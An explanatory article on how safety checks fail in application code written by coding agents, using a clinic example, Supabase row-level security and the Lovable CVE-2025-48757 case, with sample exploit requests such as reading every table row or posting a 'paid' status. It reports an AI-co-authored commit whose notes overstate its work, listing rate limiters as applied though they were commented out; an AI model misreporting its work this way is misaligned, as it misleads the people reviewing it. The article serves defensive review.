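# How safety defaults fail in AI-generated application code, and how reviewers find the failures

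## What a safety default is and when it has failed

A safety default is what software does about a risk when nobody has specified its behaviour, or when one of its checks cannot finish. Every application has such defaults. For example, a clinic's website will either show an appointment record on request or refuse, even if its designers never considered who might ask. Computer scientists have discussed whether software should allow or refuse such requests since at least 1965, and they usually advise refusing.

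Safety defaults have become more important because language models now write whole applications, including the code that decides who may read a record, delete a file or spend money. The people who request these applications mostly describe what should work and often leave out what the application should refuse. The model then decides what to refuse, in code that perhaps nobody reads. Some of the resulting checks look right and pass the tests for the feature they guard, but still let through the requests they are meant to block.

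Such a check is one kind of safeguard, which is any code or configuration meant to stop a harmful or forbidden action. Other safeguards include filters on uploaded files, spending limits and confirmations before deletion. A safeguard's enforcement point is the place in the program where it blocks or allows a request.

Much of the new code comes from coding agents, which Willison's *What is agentic engineering?* (2026) defines as agents that can write and execute code. A program sends the user's prompt and a list of tools to a language model, runs the tools the model requests, returns the results, and repeats this until the model has met the goal. The agent can therefore test its code as it works. But the loop stops once the goal is met, and an application that lets any user cancel any patient's appointment still meets the goal "patients can cancel appointments".

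Vibe coding is building software by describing it to a model, with little or no reading of the code. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, coined the term in February 2025, and people still disagree about what it covers. Willison wants to reserve it for unreviewed, prototype-quality code and objects to applying it to all code written by a model. Deng, Fan and Meng (2026) needed a rule they could apply to thousands of code repositories, so in *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* they counted an application as vibe-coded if an AI system wrote its first commit (the first saved version of the code) and at least 90% of both its commits and its lines. An application whose owner had read every line would still qualify, because the rule is based only on who wrote the code.

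### Authentication and authorization

Authentication means checking who is making a request, and authorization means checking whether that person is allowed to make it. The distinction was already standard in 1975, when Saltzer and Schroeder used an airline to illustrate authorization in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. A reservation agent may make and cancel reservations for passengers they can name. A boarding agent may also print the full passenger list for a flight, which a reservation agent may not do even after proving their identity.

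Programmers tend to shorten both "authentication" and "authorization" to "auth", which makes the two easy to confuse. The Common Weakness Enumeration, a public catalogue of software flaws run by the American non-profit MITRE, discourages the abbreviation for this reason, according to the copy of its entry in Y-Security's *CWE-863*.

### Failing closed and failing open

A safeguard fails closed if it refuses the request when the check behind it errors or lacks a setting. It fails open if it permits the request in that situation. MITRE's *Not Failing Securely ('Failing Open')* draws the category more widely, to take in any design that responds to an error by falling back to a less secure state than others it could have chosen. In code the difference can come down to one word:

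```js
let allowed = true          // "false" here would fail closed
try {
  allowed = await policy.mayRead(user, appointment)
} catch (err) {
  log(err)
}
if (!allowed) return refuse()
```

Both versions behave identically as long as the policy service responds. When the service goes down, the version above shows every appointment to everybody. Designs like this are usually meant to "fail functional" and so save on administration and support, according to the longer text of MITRE's entry in GCVE's *Not Failing Securely ('Failing Open')*.

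Saltzer and Schroeder called the general rule fail-safe defaults: "Base access decisions on permission rather than exclusion." They credit the idea to E. Glaser, in 1965. The program denies access by default and lists the conditions for allowing it. They argue for this rule because it makes mistakes easier to discover. If a programmer leaves something out of a list of permitted things, somebody with a legitimate request is refused and complains. An omission from a list of forbidden things makes the program permit what it should not, which nobody will notice in normal use. For example, if a filter on patient uploads accepts only PDF and JPEG files, the first patient to upload a PNG will be refused and can report the problem. A filter that only rejects .exe and .php files will accept a .phtml file, which some web servers also run as a program, and the mistake may go unnoticed for years.

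Fail-safe defaults settle what happens to a request that no rule covers. A second principle from the same list, complete mediation, concerns whether the request meets a check in the first place: the system must check every access to every object for authority. Saltzer and Schroeder meant this to include accesses during start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance. They also drew two practical consequences. The system needs a foolproof way to identify the source of each request, and designers should distrust any shortcut that remembers the result of an earlier check, since the person's authority may have changed in the meantime. (A clinic that lets a carer see a patient's appointments, and stores that permission for a day, will go on showing them for hours after the patient has withdrawn it.)

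Neither principle holds without exception. Saltzer and Schroeder offered them as warnings, so a violation suggests possible trouble and calls for careful review. Smith (2012), in *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles*, illustrates a fail-safe default with a shop's emergency exit, which outsiders cannot use to get in. But the same door has to let people out in a fire, and Massacci raises a similar objection in *Is 'deny access' a valid 'fail-safe default' principle*. He argues that refusing access was safe in 1975 because systems then gave people access to information, and someone whose request fails still has whatever information they had before. Refusal can be dangerous when software controls physical objects. His examples are a heating system in Lappeenranta, Finland, which rebooted repeatedly after an attack cut it off from the network, until the heating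 shut down, and the Ethiopian Airlines crash of March 2019, in which the pilots tried and failed to take control from the anti-stall software. His argument leaves the rule intact for most web applications, where a wrongful refusal usually leads only to a complaint. For an application that unlocks doors or runs a drug pump, somebody has to work out which state is safe.

### Comparing the intended policy with the code

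Failure of this kind is hard to rule out because proving that a system prevents all unauthorized use, which Saltzer and Schroeder call a negative requirement, would mean anticipating every possible threat. It is easier to define what counts as a failure. *Repairing Broken Access Control in Web Applications with LLMs* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026) does this for broken access control, the class of flaws that let people read or change things they have no right to. Its benchmark, BAC-Bench, collects 46 real cases from six open-source web applications. The best system tested repaired 79% of them.

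Let Q be the set of all requests that anyone could send to an application W. The intended policy P gives each request in Q one of two values, allow or deny, according to what the designers want or what the rules of their business demand. The implemented policy P_impl gives each request one of the same two values according to what the code does. The two policies can disagree in two directions:

```
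Vuln(W) = { q in Q : P(q) = deny   and  P_impl(q) = allow }
Over(W) = { q in Q : P(q) = allow  and  P_impl(q) = deny  }
```

Vuln(W) is the set of under-restricted requests, and Over(W) is the set of over-restricted requests. The application has an access-control vulnerability if and only if Vuln(W) contains at least one request.

Liu and colleagues wrote this for access control, but it also applies to other safeguards if requests are described in enough detail. For an upload filter, a request is a particular file that someone tries to upload. For a confirmation step, "delete the account" and "delete the account, having confirmed" are separate requests, and the policy allows only the second.

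Consider a small clinic application. An anonymous visitor, patient A and another patient, B, may each try to read A's appointment or to cancel it, which makes six requests. The clinic wants A to be able to do both, and nobody else to do either. A coding agent produces this route for reading, and a matching one for cancelling:

```js
// Private: patients only
app.get('/appointments/:id', requireAuth, async (req, res) => {
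  const appointment = await db.appointments.findById(req.params.id)
  res.json(appointment)
})
```

Here `requireAuth` blocks anyone who has not logged in. The route then fetches the appointment whose number is in the web address. B can log in with her own account, change the number, and read A's appointment.

| Request | Intended policy | Login check alone | Deny everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visitor reads | deny | deny | deny |
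| Visitor cancels | deny | deny | deny |
| A reads | allow | allow | deny (over-restricted) |
| A cancels | allow | allow | deny (over-restricted) |
| B reads | deny | allow (under-restricted) | deny |
| B cancels | deny | allow (under-restricted) | deny |

The login check allows four requests where the policy allows two, so Vuln(W) contains both of B's requests, and Over(W) is empty. A developer could easily miss this. A feature test makes a permitted request and checks that it succeeds. It passes when run as patient A, who can read and cancel the appointment. A more careful developer might add a test that logs out first and checks that the application refuses the request, but that would pass too. An exploit test, which makes a forbidden request and checks that the application refuses it, exposes the flaw when run as B.

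Exploit tests are also not enough on their own, because an application that denies everyone access passes all of them. It has no under-restriction, but it over-restricts both of A's requests and leaves the clinic without a working appointments page. Liu and colleagues report that some patches block the attack by shutting out all users.

Security engineers call B's requests horizontal violations because B reaches something that belongs to a user with the same level of privilege. If B could open the clinic administrator's billing page, the violation would be vertical. Liu and colleagues also sort these flaws by whether the missing rule applies to a function, an object or a field. The application may fail to restrict a whole function, such as the billing page. It may restrict the function but not the object, as in B's case. Or it may correctly show someone an object but expose a field that should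 be hidden, such as a doctor's private note on A's own appointment.

The definition is hard to apply mostly because P is hard to determine. Anyone can observe P_impl by sending requests, but designers rarely write the intended policy down, and the source code is often its only real specification. Suppose B is A's mother and the clinic lets parents manage their children's appointments. Then P allows B's two requests, and the login check correctly lets them through, though it is still far too weak against other patients. The code is the same whether or not B is A's mother, so a claim that a safeguard has failed is always partly a claim about what somebody wanted. In a vibe-coded application, nobody may ever have considered what B should be allowed to do, and a reviewer then has to infer P from the nature of the business or from the law.

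In the same notation, Liu and colleagues call a patch effective if it denies every request that exploits the reported flaw and adds nothing to Over(W). The first condition covers only the reported flaw. If the report describes patients reading each other's appointments, and a developer adds an ownership check only to the route for reading them, the patch is effective by this definition, but B can still cancel A's appointment.

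### Missing, defective and deliberately weak safeguards

A safeguard is missing if the program never checks the request. CVE Find's *CWE-862 Detail* (2011) reproduces MITRE's entry for this weakness, Missing Authorization. The safeguard may well exist elsewhere in the same program. In one application that Deng and colleagues audited, an agent had written a function to check for a valid key and attached it to a new group of routes, but 11 older routes stayed open.

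A safeguard is defective if its check runs but gives the wrong answer. MITRE lists this separately, as Incorrect Authorization. For example, Liu and colleagues asked a language model, Kimi K2.7-Code, to repair a flaw in the wiki platform XWiki concerning the re-enabling of disabled accounts. The model's patch tests whether the account's `disabled` property equals 1, but XWiki has no such property. It records an account's state under `active`, where 0 means disabled, so the check misses disabled accounts. The model had not received the file that defines `active`, and guessed a plausible name.

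The clinic's route is harder to classify because it authenticates but never authorizes. A strict reader would call its authorization missing, while someone who treats `requireAuth` as the safeguard would call that safeguard defective. Vuln(W) is the same under either classification.

A safeguard is deliberately weak if its author knew, or had every reason to know, that it would not hold. Deng and colleagues found a sign-in route that logged users in by email address alone, with a note that password verification would be added once the database had a password field. The application went live in that state. In another case, the agent followed the project's written instructions to disguise a secret key with a Caesar cipher, which shifts each letter a fixed distance along the alphabet, so that the key could be put in public code.

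This last category shades into the defective one. Another application in the study stored login tokens in the user's browser through a function named `securelyStoreTokens`, which relied on this:

```js
encrypt(text) {
  return btoa(text)   // Base64, for demo
}
```

Base64 is an encoding that anyone can reverse without a key. The comment shows that the weakness was deliberate. Without the comment, a reviewer could not tell whether the weakness was deliberate or a mistake, and a programmer who sees only the call to `encrypt` cannot tell either.

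Names and comments help make a defective safeguard look correct. A reviewer who sees `requireAuth` beside a route can easily mistake it for an authorization check. The comment in the clinic's code misleads more subtly because it is true. Only patients can reach the page, but B is also a patient.

People can also mistake a working feature for a safe one, and ordinary development makes this problem worse. Deng and colleagues describe code in which models relied on library functions or database fields that do not exist. Many of these inventions break the application, so somebody notices and corrects them. The ones that reach deployment break only the protection. One application called `crypto.createCipherGCM`, an encryption function that does not exist in Node.js, the platform it ran on. The surrounding code handled the resulting error, and the application went on storing secrets without effective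 encryption. Saltzer and Schroeder had already observed that such failures go unnoticed in normal use, because normal use does not usually include attempts at improper access.

A static scanner searches source code for known dangerous patterns without running it, such as a database query built from raw user input. The clinic's route contains none of these patterns. Liu and colleagues argue that broken access control has no fixed syntactic form and no data flow to trace, because whether an access is a violation depends on the rules of the business. Exploiting it also causes no crash or explicit error. A clean scan of the clinic's route may therefore be accurate for the patterns the scanner covers and still miss broken access control.

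### Four questions to ask of any check

To explain why patches fail, Liu and colleagues ask where the program enforces a check, how many request paths the check covers, how the programmer implemented it, and what it decides. They call these Position, Coverage, Mechanism and Content. The scheme refines an older standard architecture, which separates the point that intercepts a request from the logic that decides on it. It works just as well on a first draft as on a patch. Suppose the agent now replaces the lookup in the clinic's reading route with this:

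```js
const appointment = await db.appointments.findOne({
  id: req.params.id,
  patientId: req.user.id
})
if (!appointment) return res.sendStatus(404)
```

The check is well placed because it is on the path the request takes and acts before any data leaves the server. Hiding the "cancel" button on B's screen would not be enough, because B can send the request without it. A check that runs after the cancellation has reached the database is too late unless it reliably undoes the damage. Liu and colleagues favor neither one central check nor many local ones, since a central check covers more and a local check can be more exact.

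Coverage is incomplete because reading and cancelling share the same flaw, and the new lookup protects only one of them. Liu and colleagues measure coverage as k/n, where n is the number of operations or routes that share the root cause and k is the number that the patch protects, so the clinic's patch scores 1/2. They fixed n for each case before looking at any patch, so that the patches could not influence the count. However, they counted only the attack path described in the original report, so a patch with a perfect score can leave another path open.

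The mechanism here is an extra condition in the database query. The programmer could also have called an existing permission function, which keeps the code consistent and leaves less room for error, or written a new one, which is easier to get wrong. In each case, the decision must rest on information the requester cannot choose, such as `req.user.id`, which comes from the login session. If the agent had compared the appointment with a patient number sent by the browser, B could have sent A's number.

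The lookup checks the right condition, which is whether the appointment belongs to the logged-in user. GCVE's *Incorrect Authorization* reproduces MITRE's advice that role checks may not protect a user from others with the same role. Suppose an agent replaced the lookup with a natural-looking check for the patient role. Even if it placed the check correctly, applied it to both routes and built it on the application's standard permission function, the clinic would still allow the same four requests as it did with the login check.

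## Safeguards the request never passes through

The clinic's new lookup checks the right thing, but it protects an appointment only against requests that go through it. Patient B can still reach the same record through any route, connection or database address that bypasses the lookup. Flaws like this are hard to spot in review because the check itself contains no mistake.

### The path of a request

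When patient A opens her appointment, her browser sends the clinic's server a method, such as GET for reading or POST for submitting data, and a path, such as `/appointments/7`. The server's web framework looks for a matching route, which ties a method and a path to a handler, the function that responds to the request. Before calling the handler, the framework runs any middleware the programmer has attached, and each piece can pass the request on or reject it. The handler then queries the database and returns the result.

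```js
app.get('/export', exportAppointments)
app.use(requireAuth)                   // applies to the routes below
app.get('/appointments/:id', showAppointment)
```

Express, the framework in the clinic examples, works through these lines in the order the programmer wrote them. A visitor who asks for `/export` gets the whole list without logging in, because `exportAppointments` sends its reply before Express reaches `requireAuth`. Swapping the first two lines would fix it.

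A request can miss a check at any of these stages. Browser code runs on a machine the requester controls, so the requester can skip its checks by sending the request from another program. Middleware covers only some routes, and a handler may depend on middleware that nobody attached. Some databases accept requests directly from the internet, so the requester can bypass the server.

For this reason, a reviewer has to consider the whole application to establish that a check is missing, as *ABSENTIA* (Duarte, Oke and colleagues, 2026) argues. In the paper's example, a route like the clinic's original one returns an invoice by its number to any logged-in user. The line that fetches the invoice is wrong only if nothing elsewhere has already limited users to their own invoices. A reviewer therefore has to trace every route, and the 25 open-source applications in the paper's benchmark have a median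 of 220 routes, with 999 in the largest. The paper's tool first has a language model map the routes, with the checks and database queries behind each, and then judges them one by one.

### Checks that nothing calls

Sometimes a programmer writes a check that no code calls. Several documented cases involve rate limiters, which refuse further requests from someone who has sent too many in a short time. One use is to stop an attacker from trying thousands of passwords.

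DryRun Security, which sells code-scanning tools, had three coding agents (Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini) each build a racing game and a tracker for children's allergies. The prompts gave realistic product specifications but no security guidance. Every codebase defined rate-limiting middleware, but no agent connected it to the application, according to Help Net Security's *AI coding agents keep repeating decade-old security mistakes*. DryRun has a commercial interest in such findings and used its own tool to make them, so a developer's own record of the same gap is useful corroboration.

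Swanson (2026), in *SEC-2*, documents one in guru-connect, a server written in Rust. The commit, which names Claude Sonnet 4.5 as co-author, added three limiters: five requests a minute for logging in, ten for validating support codes and sixty for the rest of the interface. The limiters did not compile, because the code did not match the types that the rate-limiting library expected. The lines attaching them to the routes therefore stayed in the file as comments, roughly like this:

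```rust
// .route("/api/auth/login", post(login).layer(auth_rate_limiter()))
.route("/api/auth/login", post(login))
```

Someone who searched the project for rate limiting would have found a file with three sensible limits. Under "What Was Done", Swanson's note includes applying them to the routes, but it mentions only near the end that those lines are comments. The commit message gives the number of critical vulnerabilities fixed as five, although its five items include the rate limiting, marked as deferred, and an audit that found nothing to fix. Swanson did record the gap openly and gave it high priority.

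A single login attempt works the same way with or without the limiter, so feature tests cannot reveal the problem. The sixth login attempt within a minute exposes it, because the server should refuse that attempt but processes it as usual.

Some scanners do look for missing rate limits. CodeQL's JavaScript rule *Missing rate limiting* flags handlers that do expensive work, such as querying a database, without limiting requests. It would not apply to Swanson's Rust code. Such a rule is possible because nearly every application needs a limit on expensive requests, whereas only some need an ownership check on invoices.

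Repairs can go wrong in the same way, as in a patch for the note-taking application Usememos whose new validation code is never invoked.

### New routes and old ones

A check can also work on some routes while others stay open. The application with 11 open routes that Deng and colleagues audited appears, from the names of its routes, to process video and transcribe audio. An agent added a new group of routes, called a router, along with a check for an API key, a secret string that identifies the calling program. A simplified version looks like this:

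```js
function validateApiKey(req, res, next) {
  if (!isKnownKey(req.get('x-api-key'))) return res.sendStatus(401)
  next()
}

app.use('/api/v1', validateApiKey, v1Router)   // the new routes

// two of the 11 older routes
app.post('/whisper-transcribe', transcribeAudio)
app.post('/extract-frames-scene', extractFrames)
```

Only requests whose path begins with `/api/v1` go through `validateApiKey`. The older handlers are registered directly on `app`, outside that path, so requests to them skip this check.

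A reader of the new code would have seen one check covering a whole router, which is usually good practice. The old handlers had not changed, so someone who reviewed only the agent's latest changes might never have seen them. Even an exploit test could have missed the flaw by calling a route under `/api/v1` without a key, because the server would have refused the request and the test would have passed. A valid POST to `/whisper-transcribe` with no key exposes the flaw.

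The test request has to be valid in every other respect. If the tester forgets to include an audio file, the server may refuse the request because the file is missing, and the tester may conclude that the key check works. In a similar case from *SecProbe* (2026), an evaluation of coding agents on security flaws, changes to a configuration required both the current version number and a nonce, a value the server should accept only once. The agent left the nonce check broken, but the test still passed because a version conflict produced the expected error code.

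Deng and colleagues attribute 110 of their 1,186 vulnerabilities to agents that applied a protection in one place and not in others. They describe cases like the API key, where the agent never applied a new check to the old code, and cases where new code bypasses a check that the rest of the application already enforces.

DryRun's test produced a similar gap in every finished version of the racing game. The agents correctly built login middleware for ordinary requests, but the game also used WebSockets. A WebSocket is a connection that stays open so that the browser and the server can exchange messages at any time, which suits a multiplayer race. It starts as an ordinary request asking the server to "upgrade" the connection, and a Node.js server can handle that request separately from the Express routes:

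```js
app.use(requireAuth)     // ordinary requests

server.on('upgrade', (req, socket, head) => {
  wss.handleUpgrade(req, socket, head, joinRace)   // no login check
})
```

In this minimal version, `requireAuth` never runs for the upgrade request. A reader who checked the list of routes would find them all protected, because the WebSocket handler isn't on it. A tester can expose the flaw by opening a WebSocket connection without logging in.

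A server can prevent both problems by refusing any request to a route that nobody has classified. *NovaFabric* (2026) describes a tool for recording what AI agents do, whose server keeps a table of routes and refuses all requests to a route missing from it, even from an administrator. A test also fails the build if the table omits a route, so a programmer who forgets one finds out before release. Before version 0.107, the server passed an anonymous request to an unlisted route on to that route's own login check, which might not have existed. WebSocket routes are still outside the table and have their own checks, which a reviewer has to read individually.

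### Checks made only in the browser

Browser code is useful for checks that help the user, such as a warning that a phone number is too short. But it cannot enforce anything, just as hiding the "cancel" button from B would not stop her from cancelling A's appointment. Deng and colleagues list server-side enforcement among the rules that agents break because users seldom mention them and the visible features work without them.

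All three agents in DryRun's test made this mistake in the racing game. Their servers accepted scores, balances and unlocked items from the browser without validating them. A minimal version of the flaw looks like this:

```js
// In the browser
if (coins >= car.price) {
  save({ coins: coins - car.price, cars: [...cars, car.id] })
}

// On the server
app.post('/save', requireAuth, async (req, res) => {
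  await db.players.update(req.user.id, req.body)
  res.sendStatus(204)
})
```

The price check is correct, and the server route requires a login and changes only the player's own record. Both are in JavaScript and may sit in neighbouring files, so a reader can easily forget that the price check runs on a machine the player controls. A player with no coins can bypass the check by posting `{ "coins": 1000000 }` to `/save`. The fix is for the browser to send only the car's ID and for the server to look up the price and the player's balance.

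A real case from 2025 involved money. Linkable was a site that generated personal websites from LinkedIn profiles, for a fee of $2 that customers paid through the payment company Stripe. Palmer (2025), in *Statement on CVE-2025-48757*, reports that he sent the site a new record of his own, which included this line:

```json
"payment_status": "paid"
```

The site stored the record, and Palmer had bypassed Stripe. Nothing outside the browser required anyone to pay before the site generated a website, though someone reading the code for Linkable's pages would presumably have seen those steps in the usual order. Palmer's request went directly to the site's database, so it would also have bypassed a check in server code.

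### When the database answers the public directly

Lovable, an online platform, had generated Linkable from a description. Lovable's applications often have no server code of their own between the browser and the data. Many keep their data with Supabase, which hosts Postgres databases and gives each one a web address that browsers can query. The browser includes a key with its queries, called the anon key, which any visitor can read. Supabase makes this key public by design, but Palmer at first mistook it for the flaw.

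If the clinic worked this way, the page that lists a patient's appointments might contain this code:

```js
// In the browser
const { data } = await supabase
  .from('appointments')
  .select('date, doctor')
  .eq('patient_id', user.id)
```

It closely resembles the clinic's corrected lookup, and a reviewer could easily approve it because it has the same ownership condition. However, the lookup ran on the server, and this condition comes from the patient's own browser. When B opens the page, her browser sends the first of these requests, but she can send the second instead:

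```
GET /rest/v1/appointments?select=date,doctor&patient_id=eq.42
GET /rest/v1/appointments?select=*
```

The second request asks for every column of every appointment. Whether she gets them depends on row-level security, a Postgres feature that attaches rules to a table and applies them to each query, whatever conditions the query itself contains. If it is off, anyone with permission to query the table gets every row. If it is on and the table has no rules, ordinary users get no rows, which makes it a fail-safe default in Saltzer and Schroeder's sense. The clinic could let patients read their own appointments with a rule adapted from an example in Palmer's technical record, *CVE-2025-48757* (2025):

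```sql
ALTER TABLE appointments ENABLE ROW LEVEL SECURITY;

CREATE POLICY "Patients can view their own appointments"
ON appointments FOR SELECT
TO authenticated
USING ( (SELECT auth.uid()) = patient_id );
```

`auth.uid()` returns the ID of the logged-in user, which Supabase takes from their login token. Postgres tests the `USING` condition against each row and returns only the rows that pass. This rule covers only reading, so the clinic would need more rules before patients could book or cancel.

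Even with row-level security on, two mistakes are easy to make. One is writing a rule that reads `USING (true)`, which lets every row through. The other is storing private fields in a row the user is allowed to read, because the rules apply to whole rows. If a doctor's private note is in the same row as the appointment, A can read it by requesting all columns. Palmer recommends moving such fields to a separate table.

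Supabase turns on row-level security by default for tables created in its dashboard, but tables created with SQL need an `ALTER TABLE` statement to enable it. A coding agent that creates its tables in SQL doesn't get the safer default, so those tables lack row-level security unless the agent writes that statement.

#### How the Lovable flaw came to light

Palmer worked in developer relations at Replit, which competes with Lovable. On 20 March 2025 he changed a query that Linkable's page was sending and received the site's entire user table, including about 500 email addresses. The table had no row-level security. By his account, Lovable denied the problem on Twitter, deleted its posts and the site, and later restored the site with the $2 fee.

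To see whether other sites had the same flaw, Palmer and a colleague, Kody Low, scanned the customer projects in Lovable's showcase. They got the list of projects by manipulating a request to the showcase site, which also lacked row-level security. Their script opened each project's home page, recorded the requests the page sent to outside services, and repeated each one with the query changed to request everything. It found 303 inadequately protected endpoints (addresses that accept such requests) across 170 of 1,645 projects, about 10%.

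That figure could be too low or too high. The script checked only home pages and never logged in, so it could not find flaws deeper in an application. It also could not distinguish leaks from data that owners meant to publish, such as a table of restaurant menus. But the results included tables of users, transactions and subscriptions, along with API keys, which few owners would choose to make public.

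Palmer emailed Lovable on 21 March, and Lovable acknowledged the email three days later. On 14 April a Palantir engineer independently posted about the same flaw, after extracting home addresses and personal debts from Lovable sites. Palmer then told Lovable he would wait 45 days before publishing.

On 24 April Lovable released a security scan for its users' projects. Palmer objects that it checked only whether a table had any row-level security rule, not whether the rule was correct. A table with the rule `USING (true)` would pass.

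Palmer tested Linkable again on 24 May, when, he says, a Lovable employee was maintaining it. Row-level security now seemed to work for logged-in users. But when he removed the authorization header, which carries the login token, he could read every record and add new ones, including the one marked as paid. An anonymous visitor therefore had more access than a logged-in customer. Palmer did not publish the site's rules, but a table with an ownership rule for logged-in users and a `USING (true)` rule for anonymous ones would behave this way. A developer who tested the site only while logged in would have seen the safeguard working.

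#### Lovable's response

The flaw entered the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities as CVE-2025-48757 on 29 May 2025, with a severity score of 9.3 out of 10 in INCIBE's *CVE-2025-48757* (2025), the entry from Spain's national cybersecurity institute. According to the description, attackers could read or write arbitrary tables of sites that Lovable had generated up to 15 April without logging in. The change history in OpenCVE's *CVE-2025-48757* (2025) shows that the record first appeared without any objection from Lovable. NVD's *CVE-2025-48757 Detail* (2025), the entry in the US government's vulnerability database, is now labelled "Disputed" because Lovable argues that each customer accepts responsibility for protecting their own application's data.

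As recorded there, the objection disputes who is responsible, not whether the databases returned the data. It has some force, because only the customer knows the intended policy. Lovable cannot tell from a table of addresses whether it belongs to a shop directory or a clinic. But many users probably do not understand row-level security well, as Palmer suggested in his first email. Deng and colleagues make the more general criticism that the agent does most of the design, while responsibility for its security falls on a user who often cannot judge it.

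The gap also seems to have persisted after the CVE. VibeAudit, which sells audits of such applications, describes an anonymized job-matching service built with Lovable that had row-level security off on more than 20 tables, including some with private salary data.

Lovable could have switched on row-level security for every new table without knowing anyone's intended policy. A table without rules would then have returned nothing, and the customer would have noticed a broken page instead of publishing everyone's data. An agent asked to fix the page could still have exposed the data by writing `USING (true)`. Owners can check for that as Palmer did, by repeating one of the page's requests without the login token or the condition that limits it to one user's rows.

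## Safeguards that run but make the wrong decision

Palmer's last test of Linkable worked because he left out the login token. In early 2026, a similar request exposed the data of another Lovable application. This application did run a check on the request, but the check refused people who had logged in and admitted people who had not.

### A check that refused the wrong people

The application generated exams and graded students' answers, and Lovable featured it on its own Discover page. Taimur Khan, a tech entrepreneur, found 16 vulnerabilities in it, six of them critical, according to The Next Web's *Lovable left thousands of projects exposed for 48 days*. The worst was this guard, which Serenities AI's *Lovable App Exposes 18,000 Users* reproduces:

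```sql
IF auth.role() = 'authenticated' THEN
  RAISE EXCEPTION 'Access denied';
END IF;
```

`auth.role()` returns the role Supabase gives the request, which is `authenticated` for a logged-in user and `anon` for a visitor. `RAISE EXCEPTION` stops the function, so the lines below the guard never run for logged-in users. Several functions contained the same guard, and a visitor could use them to read every user record, delete accounts, grade students' work and send bulk emails. TechRadar's *Vibe coding service Lovable accused of hosting malware-ridden apps* adds that visitors could change credit balances.

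The application held 18,697 user records, including 4,538 student accounts. Khan summarized its logic as "if you're a logged-in user, deny access." Serenities AI sells a competing platform and recommends it in its article, but TechRadar also quotes Khan's summary.

Khan calls this a simple inversion. If so, it is odd that nobody noticed, because an application that refuses all its logged-in users should break the first time its owner tries it. Neither TechRadar nor Serenities AI explains why it kept working. Users' browsers may never have called these functions directly. Supabase has a third role, `service_role`, for an application's trusted server code. If that code called the functions for users, its requests would have passed the guard and the pages would have worked normally.

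| Caller | Role | What the guard does | Policy if users may call the function | Policy if only the server may |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visitor | `anon` | allow | deny | deny |
| Logged-in user | `authenticated` | deny | allow | deny |
| Application's server | `service_role` | allow | allow | allow |

Under the policy in the last column, the guard makes the wrong decision only for visitors. It may have been written to stop ordinary users from calling administrative functions, without accounting for requests from people who aren't logged in. This is a guess, and there are others. For example, the pages might have read their data directly from the tables and hardly used these functions.

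The guess matters for the repair. The obvious fix for an inverted check is to change `=` to `<>`, which means "is not equal to". That would shut out visitors, but it would also let any student delete any account, and it would block the server. If the functions were for the server only, a better guard would be:

```sql
IF auth.role() IS DISTINCT FROM 'service_role' THEN
  RAISE EXCEPTION 'Access denied';
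END IF;
```

This guard follows Saltzer and Schroeder's advice to base decisions on permission. It names the role it permits, whereas the original names one role to refuse and lets every other role through. `IS DISTINCT FROM` also refuses a request with no role, which would get past `<>` because SQL treats a comparison with a missing value as neither true nor false. If logged-in users needed to call some of the functions, those functions would also have to check whose account or submission the user was asking for.

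The original guard could also mislead a tester. Someone who logged in as a student, tried to delete another account and saw "Access denied" would reasonably conclude that the safeguard worked. They would have to repeat the request as a visitor to find the flaw. Khan believes a human security reviewer would have caught the flaw in seconds, which may be true of a reviewer who considers visitors. A reviewer who assumes that only logged-in users and the server call the function could easily approve the guard.

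According to TechRadar, Lovable replied that every project includes a free security scan before publication and that developers decide whether to act on its recommendations. Like Lovable's objection to the 2025 CVE, this reply leaves the customer responsible. It also leaves open whether the scan could have found this flaw. A scan that only checks for missing database rules would not have found it, because the guard existed but its condition was wrong. Palmer had criticized the 2025 version of the scan on similar grounds, and Tangermann, in *Companies Are Discovering a Grim Problem With "Vibe Coding"*, quotes Lovable's response at the time that it was "not yet where we want to be in terms of security".

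Cybernews' *Apps built on Lovable AI expose passport details and 200,000 chat messages* reports that Lovable has more recently described exposed databases as a wider set-up problem among Supabase users. That explanation fits tables with missing rules better than it fits a guard that specifies the wrong role.

### Checking the login but not the record

A far more common mistake is to check that someone has logged in but not that the record is theirs, as the clinic's original route does. Security engineers call this broken object-level authorization (BOLA) or insecure direct object reference (IDOR). *Suspected Until Inspected* (2026) notes that it tops the list of API security risks published by OWASP, a non-profit that writes guidance on web security. The same mistake can let users change, delete, approve or export other people's records as well as read them, according to *A Non-Intrusive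 Traffic Analysis Framework for Authorization Risk Detection and Coordinated Response* (2026).

The flaw is easy to overlook when the code handles the user's identity without using it. *Co-RedTeam* (2026), a paper on security testing with language-model agents, contains a teaching example in Java, which a shorter version can show:

```java
@GetMapping("/orders/{id}")
Order show(@PathVariable String id, Authentication login) {
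    String customer = login.getName();
    return orders.findById(id);
}
```

The handler receives the caller's login details and stores the caller's name in `customer`, then fetches the order by its number alone. Because these steps are on adjacent lines, a reader may assume that the lookup depends on the caller's identity. The handler should compare the order's owner with `customer` before returning anything.

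Language models also produce this flaw. In *Security Analysis of LLM-Generated Web API Backends*, a master's thesis at the University of Turku, Abdul Ali Khan (2026) had three models write server code for five tasks, including file uploads and payments. DeepSeek V3.2's code built successfully at a high rate but was also the most vulnerable, with flaws that included broken object-level authorization. Gemini 2.5 Pro struggled most with syntax and tended to write safer code that did less. The result shows that a successful build is poor evidence of an ownership check, though three models are too few to show that working code is generally less safe.

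Models seem to handle the simplest ownership rules fairly well. The security company Xint reports that the small applications it studied usually stopped one user from editing another's post, but that finer permissions broke down as applications grew. According to SecurityWeek, the security firm Tenzai had five coding agents build the same three applications and found that they got basic authorization right but did worse as the rules became more complex. Xint is a vendor reporting on its own research, but Tenzai's findings agree with it. A plausible reason is that a post has one owner, so one comparison is enough, whereas larger applications have teams, managers and records that belong to other records.

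Xint's example of a finer permission is a user who manages one board in an application but not another. To see how a check can fail here, suppose the clinic opens a second branch, and each manager may cancel appointments only at their own. An agent might write:

```js
app.delete('/branches/:branchId/appointments/:id', requireAuth,
  async (req, res) => {
    if (!await isManager(req.user.id, req.params.branchId)) {
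      return res.sendStatus(403)
    }
    await db.appointments.delete({ id: req.params.id })
    res.sendStatus(204)
  })
```

This authorization check runs on the server, takes the user's identity from the login session, and correctly establishes whether that user manages the branch named in the URL. But the code deletes the appointment by its number alone, without checking that it belongs to that branch. Suppose appointment 7 is at the south branch. The north manager can send `DELETE /branches/north/appointments/7`, pass the check, and cancel it.

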